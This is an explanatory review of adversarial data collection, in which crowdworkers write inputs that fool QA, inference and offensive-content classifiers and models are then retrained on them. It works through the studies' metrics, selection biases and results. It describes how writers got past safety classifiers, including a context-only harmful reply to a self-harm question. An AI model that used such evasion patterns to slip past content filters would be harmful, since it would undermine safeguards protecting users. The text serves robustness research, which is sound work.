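# Does training on human-written adversarial examples make models robust, or only move their failures?

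## What is adversarial data collection, and how would one tell whether it makes a model robust?

In adversarial data collection, people try to write inputs that a machine-learning model gets wrong, and they see the model's answers as they work. Other people then check that the writer's intended answer is correct. Researchers use the resulting examples as a hard test or train the model on them in the hope of fixing its mistakes.

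Adversarial data collection spread through language research from about 2019, after repeated findings that models could score well on benchmarks by relying on superficial cues. A question-answering model can often find the answer by looking for the sentence that shares the most words with the question. A person who watches the model at work can notice this shortcut and write questions on which it fails. The hope is that training on enough of these questions will stop the model from relying on the shortcut. In early multi-round studies, crowdworkers found each retrained model harder to fool, which encouraged this hope. It is less clear whether the training helps the model handle new attacks or ordinary inputs from other sources, or only makes it fail on different inputs than before.

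### The tasks and their scores

Most of the evidence comes from two tasks. In span question answering, a model reads a passage and marks the stretch of text that answers a question about it. In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a passage (the premise) and a statement (the hypothesis) and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral).

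Researchers score NLI by accuracy, and question answering by exact match (EM) and word-overlap F1. EM is the share of answers identical to the reference answer. F1 gives partial credit. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words that appear in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer). If the reference is "New York" and the model selects "New York City", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8, while EM is 0.

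A smaller group of studies attacks content classifiers, models that sort text into acceptable and unacceptable.

### One round

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) uses a typical set-up. A crowdworker sees the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, writes a question about them and highlights the answer. The model in the loop, meaning the model whose answers the workers see and try to fool, then answers the same question. The question counts as fooling the model if the overlap between the two answers has an F1 below 40%. Workers earn $0.75 for writing five questions about a passage, plus $0.15 for each question that fools the model, so fooling it all five times doubles their pay.

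*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) set the 40% threshold so that a near miss like "New York City" would still count as correct. In this version, the worker keeps rewriting the question until the model's answer falls below the threshold.

A break is an input that the model gets wrong and that human checkers confirm is a fair example. The checks are needed because writers earn a bonus when the model disagrees with them, and the easiest way to get that is to give a wrong answer or ask something with no clear answer. Studies differ in how strictly they check. Kaushik and colleagues had separate workers validate about a fifth of the questions, and discarded everything by any writer who failed on 20% or more of the validated ones. Bartolo and colleagues asked three more people to answer each question in their validation and test sets, and kept the question if at least one of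 them matched the writer's answer. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues collected at least three fresh labels for every NLI hypothesis. They kept it if all three agreed, and otherwise called in two more people and required four out of five to agree. They also removed most of the reward for cheating by paying the bonus only after an example had passed this check, as in *Models in the Loop* (2021), a study of tools that help question writers.

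A model can disagree with the writer of an example much more often than checkers confirm that the model was wrong. In the first round of *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of examples, but checkers confirmed model errors on only 18.3%.

Wallace and colleagues then continued training the model on everything they had collected so far and gave the writers the new version to begin the next round. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) names three steps of this cycle in its title and adds a fourth, "repeat". The training data usually contain more than breaks. Nie and colleagues also trained on examples that the model had got right, and used the confirmed breaks for their development and test sets and part of the training set.

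### Standard, static and dynamic collection

Standard data are examples that people write for the same task with no model in the loop. Static collection keeps the same model in the loop in every round. In dynamic collection, the researchers retrain the model before each new round, so the writers have a reason to look for new tricks once the old ones stop working. Wallace and colleagues ran all three in parallel with separate workers, and gave the static writers the same model that the dynamic writers faced in round one.

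Bartolo and colleagues point out that standard data are a limiting case of adversarial data, in which the model in the loop answers every question wrongly and so none are filtered out. Stronger models filter out more questions, and the questions that remain tend to be less like those a person would write unprompted.

A weakness of dynamic collection is that writers may learn the quirks of one trained copy of the model. Nie and colleagues guarded against this in their later rounds by training several copies and picking one at random for each turn.

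### Four things "robust" can mean

Studies of robustness can measure different things. There are four common measurements, and a model can improve on one while getting worse on another.

**Accuracy on held-out adversarial tests.** Researchers keep some of the adversarial examples out of training and score the retrained model on them. The model that the examples were written against scores zero on them by construction, so a retrained model can score higher without being more robust. Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT, a widely used language model of the time, on the same ordinary data with a different random seed, and the new copy correctly answered about a fifth of the questions that had beaten the old one. A gain beyond that baseline means that the model learned something that carries over to similar examples it has not seen.

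Models can pick up the writing habits of individual workers, so Nie and colleagues set aside a test subset by writers whose work was not used in training. Perfect accuracy is also the wrong ceiling, because the questions get harder for people too. On questions that beat the strongest model in *Beat the AI*, a randomly chosen human checker matched the writer's answer exactly only 58.7% of the time. Even a gain that accounts for both problems shows only that the model does better on examples written to fool its earlier version, and leaves open what failures a person could find in the new one.

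**Accuracy on out-of-domain tests.** These tests can show whether retraining helped or hurt on data from another source, which nobody wrote to fool the model in training. Kaushik and colleagues used 12 existing question-answering datasets. Wallace and colleagues had NLI researchers write 1,000 examples with no model in the loop, on the same ten passages that the crowdworkers used. However, one of the 12 datasets, DROP, was itself collected adversarially against an older model, so a gain there may be closer to a held-out adversarial result.

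These tests, like any ordinary sample, measure rare failures poorly. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, trained a classifier to catch story continuations in which a character gets hurt. They labelled 100,033 ordinary snippets, of which 2,447 were injurious. Each of their four classifier versions missed two or three of these, a difference too small to rank the versions.

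Both kinds of test accuracy also require a comparison with a model trained on the same amount of standard data. Otherwise, a gain may come only from training on more examples.

**The fooling rate or time per break of fresh attackers.** Researchers have fresh attackers try to break the retrained model. The fooling rate is the share of their written examples that are breaks. Time per break is the total time the attackers spent divided by the number of breaks they found. In *Dynabench*, a web platform for this kind of collection, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) propose tracking progress by the error rate against live humans, arguing that the worst case matters more than the average for systems that people will interact with. Of the four measurements, this one comes closest to what a defender wants to know.

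This measure is also the easiest to confound, because it depends on the writers as well as the model. Writers may improve with practice, which would hide real gains in the model. *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022), a report from a team that took part in a collection contest, recommends trial runs partly because familiarity with the task might make annotators more productive. Crowds also differ, and in the study by Wallace and colleagues the fooling rate for the static model varied from round to round even though the model never changed. The rules can change between rounds too. Nie and colleagues allowed five tries per passage in their first round and ten afterwards.

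Ziegler and colleagues controlled for much of this. They assigned each attacker to a random classifier version each day, did not reveal which one, and divided working time about equally among the versions. But time per break measures only the effort needed to find a failure. It doesn't measure how many failures remain, and it can rise because attackers keep trying tricks that no longer work.

To build a cross-version table, the researchers keep every version of the model and the set of examples people found that made each version fail, then run every version on every set. The invented figures below are error rates for a model before and after one repair.

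| | Breaks found against the old version | Breaks found against the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 100% | 95% in one case, 15% in another |
| New version | 30% | 100% |

The two values of 100% hold by construction. The 30% means that retraining fixed most of the old breaks. The top-right cell shows whether retraining also introduced new failures. If the old version fails on 95% of the new breaks, those weaknesses already existed and the attackers had not needed to use them. If it fails on only 15%, the old version handled most of those inputs correctly, and retraining introduced the failures. Ziegler and colleagues interpret their own table this way.

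Of the four measurements, only this one can separate old failures from new ones, but it has blind spots. Random variation is again a problem. If changing only the seed lets a model answer a fifth of another copy's breaks, then an old version getting 20% of the new breaks right is not evidence of damage. The table also contains only the failures people found, so it misses any weakness that no writer tried. And the collection rules can leave the cell for new failures empty. Dinan and colleagues asked their later writers to get past both the original classifier and the latest one, so a message that only the retrained classifier got wrong could not enter their data.

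### Regions, shares and error rates

Some notation makes the possible conflict between these measurements exact. Divide the inputs that a model meets into regions, groups of similar inputs. A failure region is one on which the model tends to fail for the same reason. Region $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of all inputs, and the model errs on a fraction $e_k$ of them. Total failure is

$$E = \sum_k p_k e_k .$$

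Suppose there are three regions. Attackers find the third, which is small and very weak, and the researchers retrain on the breaks.

| Region | Share $p_k$ | Error before | Third region repaired | Repaired, with damage to the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.08 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Total failure | | 3.5% | 2.7% | 3.6% |

The repair alone lowers total failure by 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 points. A rise of 0.8 / 0.90 ≈ 0.89 points in the first region's error would cancel this, and a test set of a few hundred examples would not detect a rise that small.

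In the damaged case, accuracy on the attacked region rises from 50% to 90%. Accuracy on a held-out test made only of inputs from that region that broke the old version rises even more, from zero to at least 80%. New attackers also need more tries. If each try in a region succeeds with probability $e_k$, an attacker who goes straight for the weakest region needs two tries on average before the repair and five after it, when the second region has become the weakest. The overall loss shows up only in a sample of ordinary inputs, and its cause only in the cross-version table, where at least half of the remaining errors in the attacked region are on inputs that the old version got right.

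The verdict also depends on which source of inputs the shares describe. For another source, with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the same error rates within each region, the same retraining cuts total failure from 16.5% to 9%, even counting the damage it does. An attacker who can choose any input ignores the shares and looks for the largest $e_k$, which fell from 50% to 20%.

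## Does the retrained model do better on new adversarial examples?

Retraining on human-written adversarial examples makes a model much better on held-out examples from the rounds it trained on. The evidence that it also helps on the next round, which people write after the retraining, is weaker. Most of this evidence comes from four studies from 2019 and 2020. Part of each of their largest gains comes from how the researchers chose the test examples.

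### What the four studies collected

Dinan and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on 114,656 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, about a tenth of them offensive. Crowdworkers then wrote messages that they considered unfit for a friendly chat with a stranger but that the classifier labeled safe. The researchers collected three rounds of 1,000 such messages and retrained the classifier after each round on all the data so far. For comparison, they trained a parallel series of classifiers on 3,000 offensive messages that workers wrote without trying to fool a model. Each round's test set has 100 offensive messages and 900 safe ones. The score is F1 for the offensive class, which combines precision (the share of flagged messages that are offensive) and recall (the share of offensive messages that are flagged).

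Nie and colleagues worked on a larger scale. In the first round, their writers tried to fool a BERT model trained on SNLI and MNLI, two large standard NLI datasets. In the next two rounds, they tried to fool versions of RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, that had also trained on the earlier adversarial rounds. The three rounds added 16,946, 45,460 and 100,459 training examples. The test sets contain only confirmed breaks, split equally among the three labels, so random guessing scores 33%.

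Bartolo and colleagues ran one round of question collection against each of three question-answering models, without retraining between collections. The models were BiDAF (which predates large pre-trained models), BERT and RoBERTa. All three had trained on SQuAD, a widely used set of standard questions, and they scored 77.5, 90.3 and 93.6 F1 on its validation set. Writers produced 10,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions against each model.

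In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) trained a hate-speech classifier on 41,255 entries, collected over four rounds from 20 trained annotators instead of an open crowd. Their starting model was a RoBERTa classifier trained on 468,928 entries from 11 public datasets. From round 2 on, half of the entries were perturbations, which are small edits to an existing entry that flip its correct label. For example, an annotator might change the target of a complaint from a minority group to "the local council". Annotators wrote the perturbations without seeing the model's answers.

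### Why a fresh copy looks better without learning anything

A model scores zero on examples selected because they fooled it, so even a copy that differs only in its random seed looks better on them.

Suppose that writers produce 100 questions. Forty of them defeat every copy of the model, and each of the other sixty defeats any given copy with a probability of one in six. The copy in the loop fails on about 50 questions, and the researchers keep those 50 as the test. A second copy fails on the same 40, but on only one or two of the other ten. It scores about 17% where the first copy scored zero, although it has learned nothing new. In general, let $q$ be the probability that a copy fails on a given question, and suppose that copies fail independently of one another. The second copy's error rate on the kept questions is then

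$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[q^2]}{\mathbb{E}[q]},$$

which is below 100% unless every question defeats either all copies or none.

Bartolo and colleagues measured this effect by training ten new copies of each model on the original data. The table gives the new copies' exact-match scores on the test questions that the original copy got wrong.

| Model | Original copy | Fresh copies, same data | Trained on 10,000 of its own breaks | Trained on SQuAD plus its own breaks |
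|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 0.0 | 11.6 | 5.3 | 14.4 |
| BERT | 0.0 | 18.9 | 37.4 | 43.7 |
| RoBERTa | 0.0 | 16.1 | 30.2 | 34.7 |

For BERT and RoBERTa, about half of the apparent rise from zero would have happened without any adversarial training data. The rest is a real gain, much larger than the variation between seeds. BiDAF barely improved after training on the examples written to fool it.

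None of the other three studies reports such a baseline, but a comparison in *Adversarial NLI* gives a similar result. BERT scored zero on the round 1 test by construction and 44.2% after training on round 1. RoBERTa, trained only on SNLI and MNLI, scored 47.6% on the same test. Replacing BERT with a stronger model therefore raised the score slightly more than retraining it did.

The next round's test is biased against the retrained model, because writers in round 2 try to fool the model that has just trained on round 1, and the researchers keep the examples that succeed. RoBERTa trained through round 1 therefore scored only 19.3% on Nie and colleagues' round 2 test, while RoBERTa without the round 1 data scored 24.2%. This doesn't mean that training on round 1 did harm. A fair comparison would use only models that the writers weren't trying to fool in that round.

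### Scores on rounds that the model trained on

Annotators tried to fool BERT only in round 1 of *Adversarial NLI*, so its later scores give that fairer comparison. The table shows BERT's accuracy as Nie and colleagues added rounds to its training data.

| BERT's training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| + round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 |
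| + rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 |
| + rounds 1, 2 and 3 | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 |

Adding round 2 or round 3 to the training data raised accuracy on that round's test by about 13 points. RoBERTa made larger gains. Trained on the standard data plus all three rounds, it scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% on the tests for rounds 1, 2 and 3, up from 47.6%, 25.4% and 22.1% when trained on SNLI and MNLI alone.

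It is unclear how much of this gain comes from better inference. Nie and colleagues trained another RoBERTa model on the same data but gave it only the hypothesis, without the premise. This model scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3, within three points of the model that read both texts. They conclude that the tests were too hard for the models of the time. But the result also means that a model can raise its score most of the way from 25% to 49% by learning how people phrase adversarial hypotheses with each label. Round 1 is better evidence of real learning, because there the full model beat the hypothesis-only model by 24 points.

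Dinan and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their classifier trained on all three adversarial rounds scored 78.2, 62.1 and 59.9 F1 on the three rounds' tests, while one trained on all 3,000 standard messages scored 68.6, 31.8 and 13.7. Training on standard messages helped almost as much against the first round but did little against the later two. The standard messages contained profanity far more often (18.2%, against 1.2% to 2.6% in the adversarial rounds), while the adversarial ones relied more on negation, figurative language and background knowledge.

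Nie and colleagues also kept the training set the same size, but did so by replacing part of the SNLI and MNLI data with adversarial examples. Accuracy on the three adversarial development sets rose from 45.1% to 72.6%, from 26.1% to 42.9%, and from 27.1% to 42.0%. Neither study reports randomly assigning writers to adversarial or standard collection, as Kaushik and colleagues later did.

### Scores on the next round

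In the same BERT table, training on earlier rounds helped slightly with the next one. Adding round 1 to the training data raised BERT's score on round 2 from 28.9% to 32.6%, and adding round 2 raised its score on round 3 from 29.3% to 33.4%. These gains are about a third of what BERT gained from training on the round itself, and they brought it only to the level of random guessing. They may understate the benefit somewhat, since the writers were looking for RoBERTa's weaknesses, which overlap with BERT's. For RoBERTa, the only comparison that avoids the zero-by-construction problem skips a round. A copy trained through round 1 scored 22.0% on round 3, and a copy with no adversarial training scored 22.4%.

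In the study by Dinan and colleagues, most of the next-round scores are zero by construction, since writers had to get past both the original classifier and the latest one. An informative exception is the classifier trained through round 1, which caught 22 of the 100 offensive messages in the round 3 test. A classifier trained on an equal number of standard messages caught 7, and one trained on three times as many caught 8. So adversarial training helped somewhat against later attacks, although 78 of the 100 messages still got through.

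Vidgen and colleagues' test sets include entries that did not fool the model in the loop, so that model does not score zero. They report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the hateful and non-hateful classes.

| RoBERTa's training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| + round 1 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
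| + rounds 1 and 2 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| + rounds 1, 2 and 3 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

The gains were uneven across rounds. Round 1 data helped on round 2 but not on rounds 3 and 4. Round 2 data raised scores on both later rounds by about 14 points, and round 3 data then added only one point on round 4. The likely reason is that the project changed its instructions in round 2, when annotators began writing perturbations and the researchers gave them a list of 22 ways of phrasing hateful and harmless text that earlier work had found confusing for classifiers. Perturbations also make up half of each later test. A model trained on the round 2 data alone, roughly 8,000 entries, scored 77.4 on round 3 and 74.9 on round 4, about as well as models trained on everything. Much of the improvement on later rounds therefore seems to come from this change in the kind of data, and less from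 repeating the cycle.

Vidgen and colleagues also found that round 2 scores were high when the same annotators contributed to the training and test data, but dropped substantially when some annotators appeared only in the test data. For all the scores above, about half of each test set came from annotators who were absent from the training data. Testing on new writers made less difference in *Adversarial NLI*, where the fully retrained RoBERTa scored 53.7% overall and 49.7% on examples by writers it had never trained on.

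### How often writers fooled each model

Fooling rates avoid the zero-by-construction problem because they also count the writers' attempts that failed to fool the model. But the studies count different things, so the rows below cannot be compared with each other.

| Study | What the rate counts | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinan and colleagues | Messages that got past both the original and the latest classifier | 74.3% | 31.1% | 18.3% | 76.8% (replies in a conversation) |
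| Nie and colleagues | Confirmed breaks | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% | |
| Vidgen and colleagues | Entries that the latest model misclassified | 54.7% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 27.7% |

The drop is easiest to interpret in the study by Dinan and colleagues, because they ran every message through both the original classifier and the latest one. The original classifier passed 74.3% of the messages as safe in round 1, 75.8% in round 2 and 83.2% in round 3, so the writers had not become worse at fooling it. The latest classifier passed only 31.7% of the round 2 messages and 19.1% of the round 3 messages. This is good evidence that retraining made this kind of attack harder, at least for crowdworkers with two tries per point.

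The gain shrank when the form of the attack changed. For a fourth round, workers saw part of a conversation and wrote an offensive reply to it. Many replies were offensive only in context, such as "Yes, you should definitely do it!" in answer to "Should I hurt myself?". The classifier judged each message alone, and 76.8% of the replies got past both the original and the latest retrained version. Retraining still helped a little, since the latest version caught 21.8% of the replies and the original caught 5.5%. The best new classifier, which was trained on these conversations and read the context, scored 66.4 F1 on a held-out set.

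In *Adversarial NLI*, the share of examples confirmed to fool the model more than halved from round 1 to round 2, and the median time to find one rose from 125 to 189 seconds. But three things had changed by round 2: the model had trained on round 1, RoBERTa had replaced BERT, and writers faced a randomly chosen copy of the model on each turn. Bartolo and colleagues found that a stronger model can be harder to fool even without adversarial training. Their writers fooled BiDAF 59.4% of the time, BERT 47.1% and RoBERTa 44.0%. The difference between BERT and RoBERTa was small, so the change of model probably doesn't explain all of the drop in *Adversarial NLI*, though the tasks are too different to be sure. In round 3, which added news, fiction and other kinds of text, the *Adversarial NLI* rate rose slightly, but on Wikipedia passages alone it continued to fall, to 6.9%.

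Vidgen and colleagues found that annotators fooled the model at almost the same rate in rounds 3 and 4. They argue that the rate understates the model's progress, because annotators gained experience and drew on real hate sites for their later entries. But ten of the 20 annotators joined only for the last four weeks, and the rates from round 2 on appear to include perturbations, which annotators wrote without feedback from the model. The rate also varied widely by kind of hate. Over the whole project, threatening language fooled the model 18.2% of the time. Subtle or implicit abuse fooled it 46.4% of the time, and that rate did not decline steadily from round 2 to round 4. Three or four rounds are too few to show whether progress has stopped or only paused, which is one reason Wallace and colleagues later ran a 20-round study.

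### Data from weak models and data from strong ones

Adversarial examples written against an old model can help train a new one only if the two models share some failures. Bartolo and colleagues tested this by training each of their three models on questions that each of the others had answered incorrectly. The table gives RoBERTa's F1 after training on 10,000 questions from a single source.

| RoBERTa's training questions | SQuAD test | Questions that beat BiDAF | Questions that beat BERT | Questions that beat RoBERTa |
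|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| Questions that beat BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| Questions that beat BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| Questions that beat RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

Training on questions that had fooled BiDAF, by far the weakest model, raised RoBERTa's score on questions that had fooled RoBERTa itself from 22.1 to 39.9. Training on questions that had fooled RoBERTa raised it only slightly more, to 41.0. The BiDAF questions also lowered RoBERTa's SQuAD score less, and writers found them more easily. The similar gains suggest that questions that fool a weak model share much of their structure with questions that fool a strong one. Bartolo and colleagues labelled 100 questions from each set by hand and found that the passage stated the answer almost word for word in 57% of SQuAD questions, but in only 8% of those that fooled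 BiDAF. Training on any of the adversarial sets gives a model more questions that it can't answer by matching words.

Training a weaker model on questions that had beaten a stronger one helped only if the weaker model was capable enough to learn from them. After training on questions that had beaten RoBERTa, BERT had an F1 of 45.9 on questions that had beaten BERT, compared with 27.3 after training on the same number of SQuAD questions and 47.9 after training on its own adversarial questions. BiDAF's F1 on its own adversarial questions was 13.5 after training on RoBERTa's, compared with 15.7 after training on SQuAD questions, and its F1 on SQuAD fell from 54.3 to 20.2.

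The advantage of training on questions written to fool weaker models disappeared when Bartolo and colleagues added all of SQuAD to the training set. On questions written to fool RoBERTa, RoBERTa then scored 42.4 after training with the BiDAF questions, 43.7 with the BERT questions and 45.9 with the RoBERTa questions. They suggest that RoBERTa overfits to the adversarial questions when it trains on them alone, and that a large amount of standard data reduces this.

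Some weaknesses persisted regardless of the training data. After training on SQuAD and all three adversarial sets, BERT beat RoBERTa on the questions that had fooled RoBERTa (54.2 against 52.7), and RoBERTa beat BERT on the questions that had fooled BERT (65.1 against 62.2). In *Adversarial NLI*, BERT and another model, XLNet, likewise beat the fully retrained RoBERTa on round 3, where writers had tried to fool RoBERTa. The selection effect explains part of this pattern, but Nie and colleagues take it as a sign that the writers found weaknesses in RoBERTa that more examples alone do not fix.

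### What happened on the original tests

The effect of retraining on ordinary performance depended largely on how much standard data stayed in the training mix. In *Adversarial NLI*, adding all the adversarial rounds to RoBERTa's training data left its accuracy on SNLI at 92.6% and raised it on MNLI from 90.8% to 91.0%. BERT lost about one point on MNLI. RoBERTa trained on the adversarial rounds alone scored only 83.5% on SNLI and 86.3% on MNLI, but it had far fewer training examples.

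Question answering followed the same pattern. RoBERTa lost between 3 and 11 points of F1 on SQuAD when it trained only on adversarial questions, and it lost the most when it trained on questions the strongest model had gotten wrong. When it trained on all of SQuAD plus any one of the adversarial sets, its F1 was between 86.5 and 86.7, compared with 86.3 before.

Dinan and colleagues did see a loss even though they kept the Wikipedia comments in training. F1 on the Wikipedia test fell from 83.4 to 78.0 over three adversarial rounds, while the classifier trained on the standard messages ended at 82.1. The retrained classifier's recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, but its precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%, so more than a quarter of the comments it flagged were harmless. Part of the cause is probably that the researchers set its decision threshold on the adversarial validation data. The extra flagging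 also makes the falling fooling rate harder to interpret, because the writers attacked only by trying to pass offensive messages off as safe. A classifier that flags more harmless messages is harder to fool in this way even if it is no better at telling offensive messages from harmless ones.

Vidgen and colleagues had annotators write both hateful and harmless entries to fool the model, but they give no score on the public data that trained their first model. They tested on HateCheck instead, a set of 3,728 entries that covers 29 kinds of hateful and harmless expression. Accuracy rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the last. They warn that HateCheck is not fully independent, because the phrasings they gave annotators in round 2 target similar weaknesses. After round 1, though, the model recognised 91% of HateCheck's hateful entries but only 67% of the harmless ones, a lower share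 than the original model recognised.

Nie and colleagues also tested RoBERTa on examples that another group had generated by rule, with no model in the loop. Adding the adversarial rounds to the training data raised its accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6% and on antonyms by four or five points. Its scores for negation, word overlap, spelling errors and long inputs changed by less than a point. In a sample of 500 examples that fooled the model in round 1, 38% involved numbers or quantities, so the largest gain came on a skill that writers had attacked often.

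### Newer models on the old rounds

Researchers still use these test sets. *The ROI of Small Examples* (2026), which studies how to choose worked examples for a prompt of limited length, includes round 3 of *Adversarial NLI*. The language models classify each new premise and hypothesis using a few labelled examples in the prompt, without retraining.

A high score on such a test would show that a current model can handle inputs that once beat RoBERTa, but not that adversarial retraining works. A newer model differs from RoBERTa in size, training data and much else, and it may have been trained on the test itself, which has been public for years. Even in 2020, changing the model was enough to recover much of the loss. RoBERTa trained on SQuAD alone scored 64.3 F1 on the questions that had beaten BiDAF, where people scored 78.5. To learn whether retraining protects a current model, researchers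 would need new writers to attack that model before and after retraining.

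## Does adversarial data beat the same amount of standard data?

Models trained on adversarial questions usually do better on other adversarial questions than models trained on the same number of standard ones. The evidence conflicts on how the two compare on ordinary questions from other sources. In the main experiment, by Kaushik and colleagues, models trained on adversarial data did worse on most of 12 existing datasets. In a smaller experiment published later the same year, they did as well or better on all 12.

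Both experiments randomly assigned writers to adversarial or standard collection. The earlier studies mostly compared adversarial examples with standard data written by different people, at a different time and about different texts, so any of these differences could explain a gap in scores.

### Three groups of writers and the same passages

In the study by Kaushik and colleagues, 741 of the 984 crowdworkers wrote questions. The researchers randomly assigned each writer to one of three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA (a pre-trained model from 2020), and the third wrote questions with no model to fool. Both models had been trained on the same 23,100 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries. All three groups saw the same passages and got the same base pay, but the two adversarial groups could also earn a bonus for fooling their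 model.

Random assignment makes the groups of writers comparable, but the training sets could still differ in size and topic, because some passages make it easier to write a question that fools a model. Kaushik and colleagues therefore matched the sets passage by passage. They began with the passages on which at least one of a writer's five questions had fooled BERT. Suppose that two of the five did. The passage then contributes two questions to each of three sets:

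- the "fooled" set gets the two questions that fooled BERT;
- the "random" set gets two questions drawn at random from the same five, whether or not they fooled BERT;
- the "standard" set gets two questions drawn at random from those that a writer with no model in the loop wrote about the same passage.

The three resulting training sets have about 11,300 questions each, with the same passages and the same number of questions per passage. The researchers built three more sets of about 14,700 questions each in the same way for ELECTRA, then trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on each of the six sets.

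| Comparison | What differs between the sets |
|---|---|
| Fooled and random | Whether every question beat the model |
| Random and standard | Whether the writer was trying to beat a model |
| Fooled and standard | Both |

The fooled and random sets overlap. In the example, each of the two random draws has a two in five chance of being a question that fooled BERT. Comparing the sets therefore understates the effect of keeping only the questions that fool the model.

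The adversarial writers saw a model's answers, had different instructions from the standard writers and could double their pay. We can't tell from the study which of these differences changed their questions.

### Results on adversarial tests

The adversarial tests were the three sets that Bartolo and colleagues had collected a year earlier, with other writers and passages. The table gives RoBERTa's exact-match scores.

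| Test questions | Trained on standard questions | Trained on questions that fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that beat BiDAF | 40.0 | 46.3 |
| Questions that beat BERT | 20.0 | 30.2 |
| Questions that beat RoBERTa | 12.8 | 21.9 |

The gaps of 6 to 10 points (the paper's running text gives slightly different figures) cannot come from extra training data, since both models trained on the same number of questions about the same passages. The selection effect from the previous section may explain a small part of the gaps. Bartolo and colleagues' writers tried to fool models trained on ordinary SQuAD questions, and a model trained on standard questions probably shares more failures with those models than one trained on adversarial questions does.

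Even the higher score on the questions that beat RoBERTa, 21.9, is far below the 58.7 that human checkers reached.

The advantage also depended on the model. BERT and RoBERTa generally gained from adversarial data. When ELECTRA trained on the random set written against BERT, it gained only about three points on the questions that fooled RoBERTa. When it trained on questions written against ELECTRA, it did no better than with standard data.

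### Results on twelve datasets from other sources

The 12 out-of-domain datasets come from MRQA, a 2019 competition on generalisation in question answering. They include news stories, trivia, film plots, biomedical abstracts and school exams.

Here BERT did significantly better on 9 of the 12 datasets after training on standard questions than after training on questions written to fool it. On six of them the difference was more than 10 points of exact match. On the biomedical questions (BioASQ), it scored 35.1 after training on standard questions and 23.5 after training on the questions written to fool it. These losses are as large as the gains RoBERTa made on adversarial tests.

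RoBERTa and ELECTRA mostly showed the same pattern, with two exceptions. On Natural Questions, adversarial and standard training gave about equal scores, perhaps because the study's passages came from that dataset. On DROP, a dataset of questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic, adversarial data often helped. RoBERTa scored about seven points higher after training on the random set written against ELECTRA than after training on standard questions. This improvement is more like a gain on the adversarial tests, because DROP's writers also worked against a model, and Kaushik and colleagues' adversarial writers asked more questions about numbers than the standard group did.

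Each model in this comparison started from general pre-training and learned question answering from only one of the matched sets, so these results do not show that adversarial data damaged a working question-answering model. A lower score on BioASQ means that BERT learned less about answering biomedical questions from 11,300 adversarial questions than from 11,300 standard ones. A developer who wants to repair a trained model faces a different choice, which the experiments with the original data come closer to testing.

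### Trying to fool the model mattered more than succeeding

The random sets usually beat the fooled sets on the adversarial tests and on the 12 datasets. This is surprising if adversarial data is useful because it exposes failures, since every question in the fooled sets exposes one and many in the random sets do not.

One likely reason is that selecting for model errors also selects for writer errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that writers mark a wrong answer on 5% of their questions, that the model disagrees with all of these, and that it fails on 25% of the sound questions. Out of 1,000 questions, the model then disagrees with the writer on 50 flawed ones and about 238 sound ones. Flawed questions make up 5% of what people wrote but 17% of the questions that count as fooling the model:

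$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.25} \approx 0.17 .$$

Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check only a sample of the questions, so some flawed ones probably remained.

Keeping only the questions that fool the model also narrows the training data. It excludes questions that the model answers correctly, which can still be useful for training because they may use unusual wording or draw on a part of the passage that a standard writer would ignore. It also lets in some questions that fool only one copy of the model by chance.

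*Generalized but not Robust?* (2022), a comparison of ways to change training data, gives some support to the idea that narrowing the data makes models worse. Adding data improved both out-of-domain accuracy and resistance to adversarial changes in the input. Filtering the training set, which earlier work had found helpful for natural language inference, lowered out-of-domain accuracy on question answering. Keeping only the questions a model got wrong is also filtering, though the study did not test that filter.

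On the 12 datasets, the random sets did better than the sets of examples that fooled the model, but standard data still beat adversarial data in most comparisons.

### Adding the original training data

Developers rarely discard the data they already have, so Kaushik and colleagues also trained each model on the original 23,100 questions plus one of the new sets. In the experiments with BERT's sets, new questions make up about a third of this combined training data. Because the models share the other two thirds, their scores are likely to differ less.

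BERT and RoBERTa still generally did better on the adversarial tests with adversarial additions than with standard ones, and adversarial additions still brought no clear benefit on the 12 datasets. But ELECTRA's small advantage from adversarial additions on the adversarial tests disappeared. When the adversarial questions had been written against ELECTRA, standard additions were about one point better.

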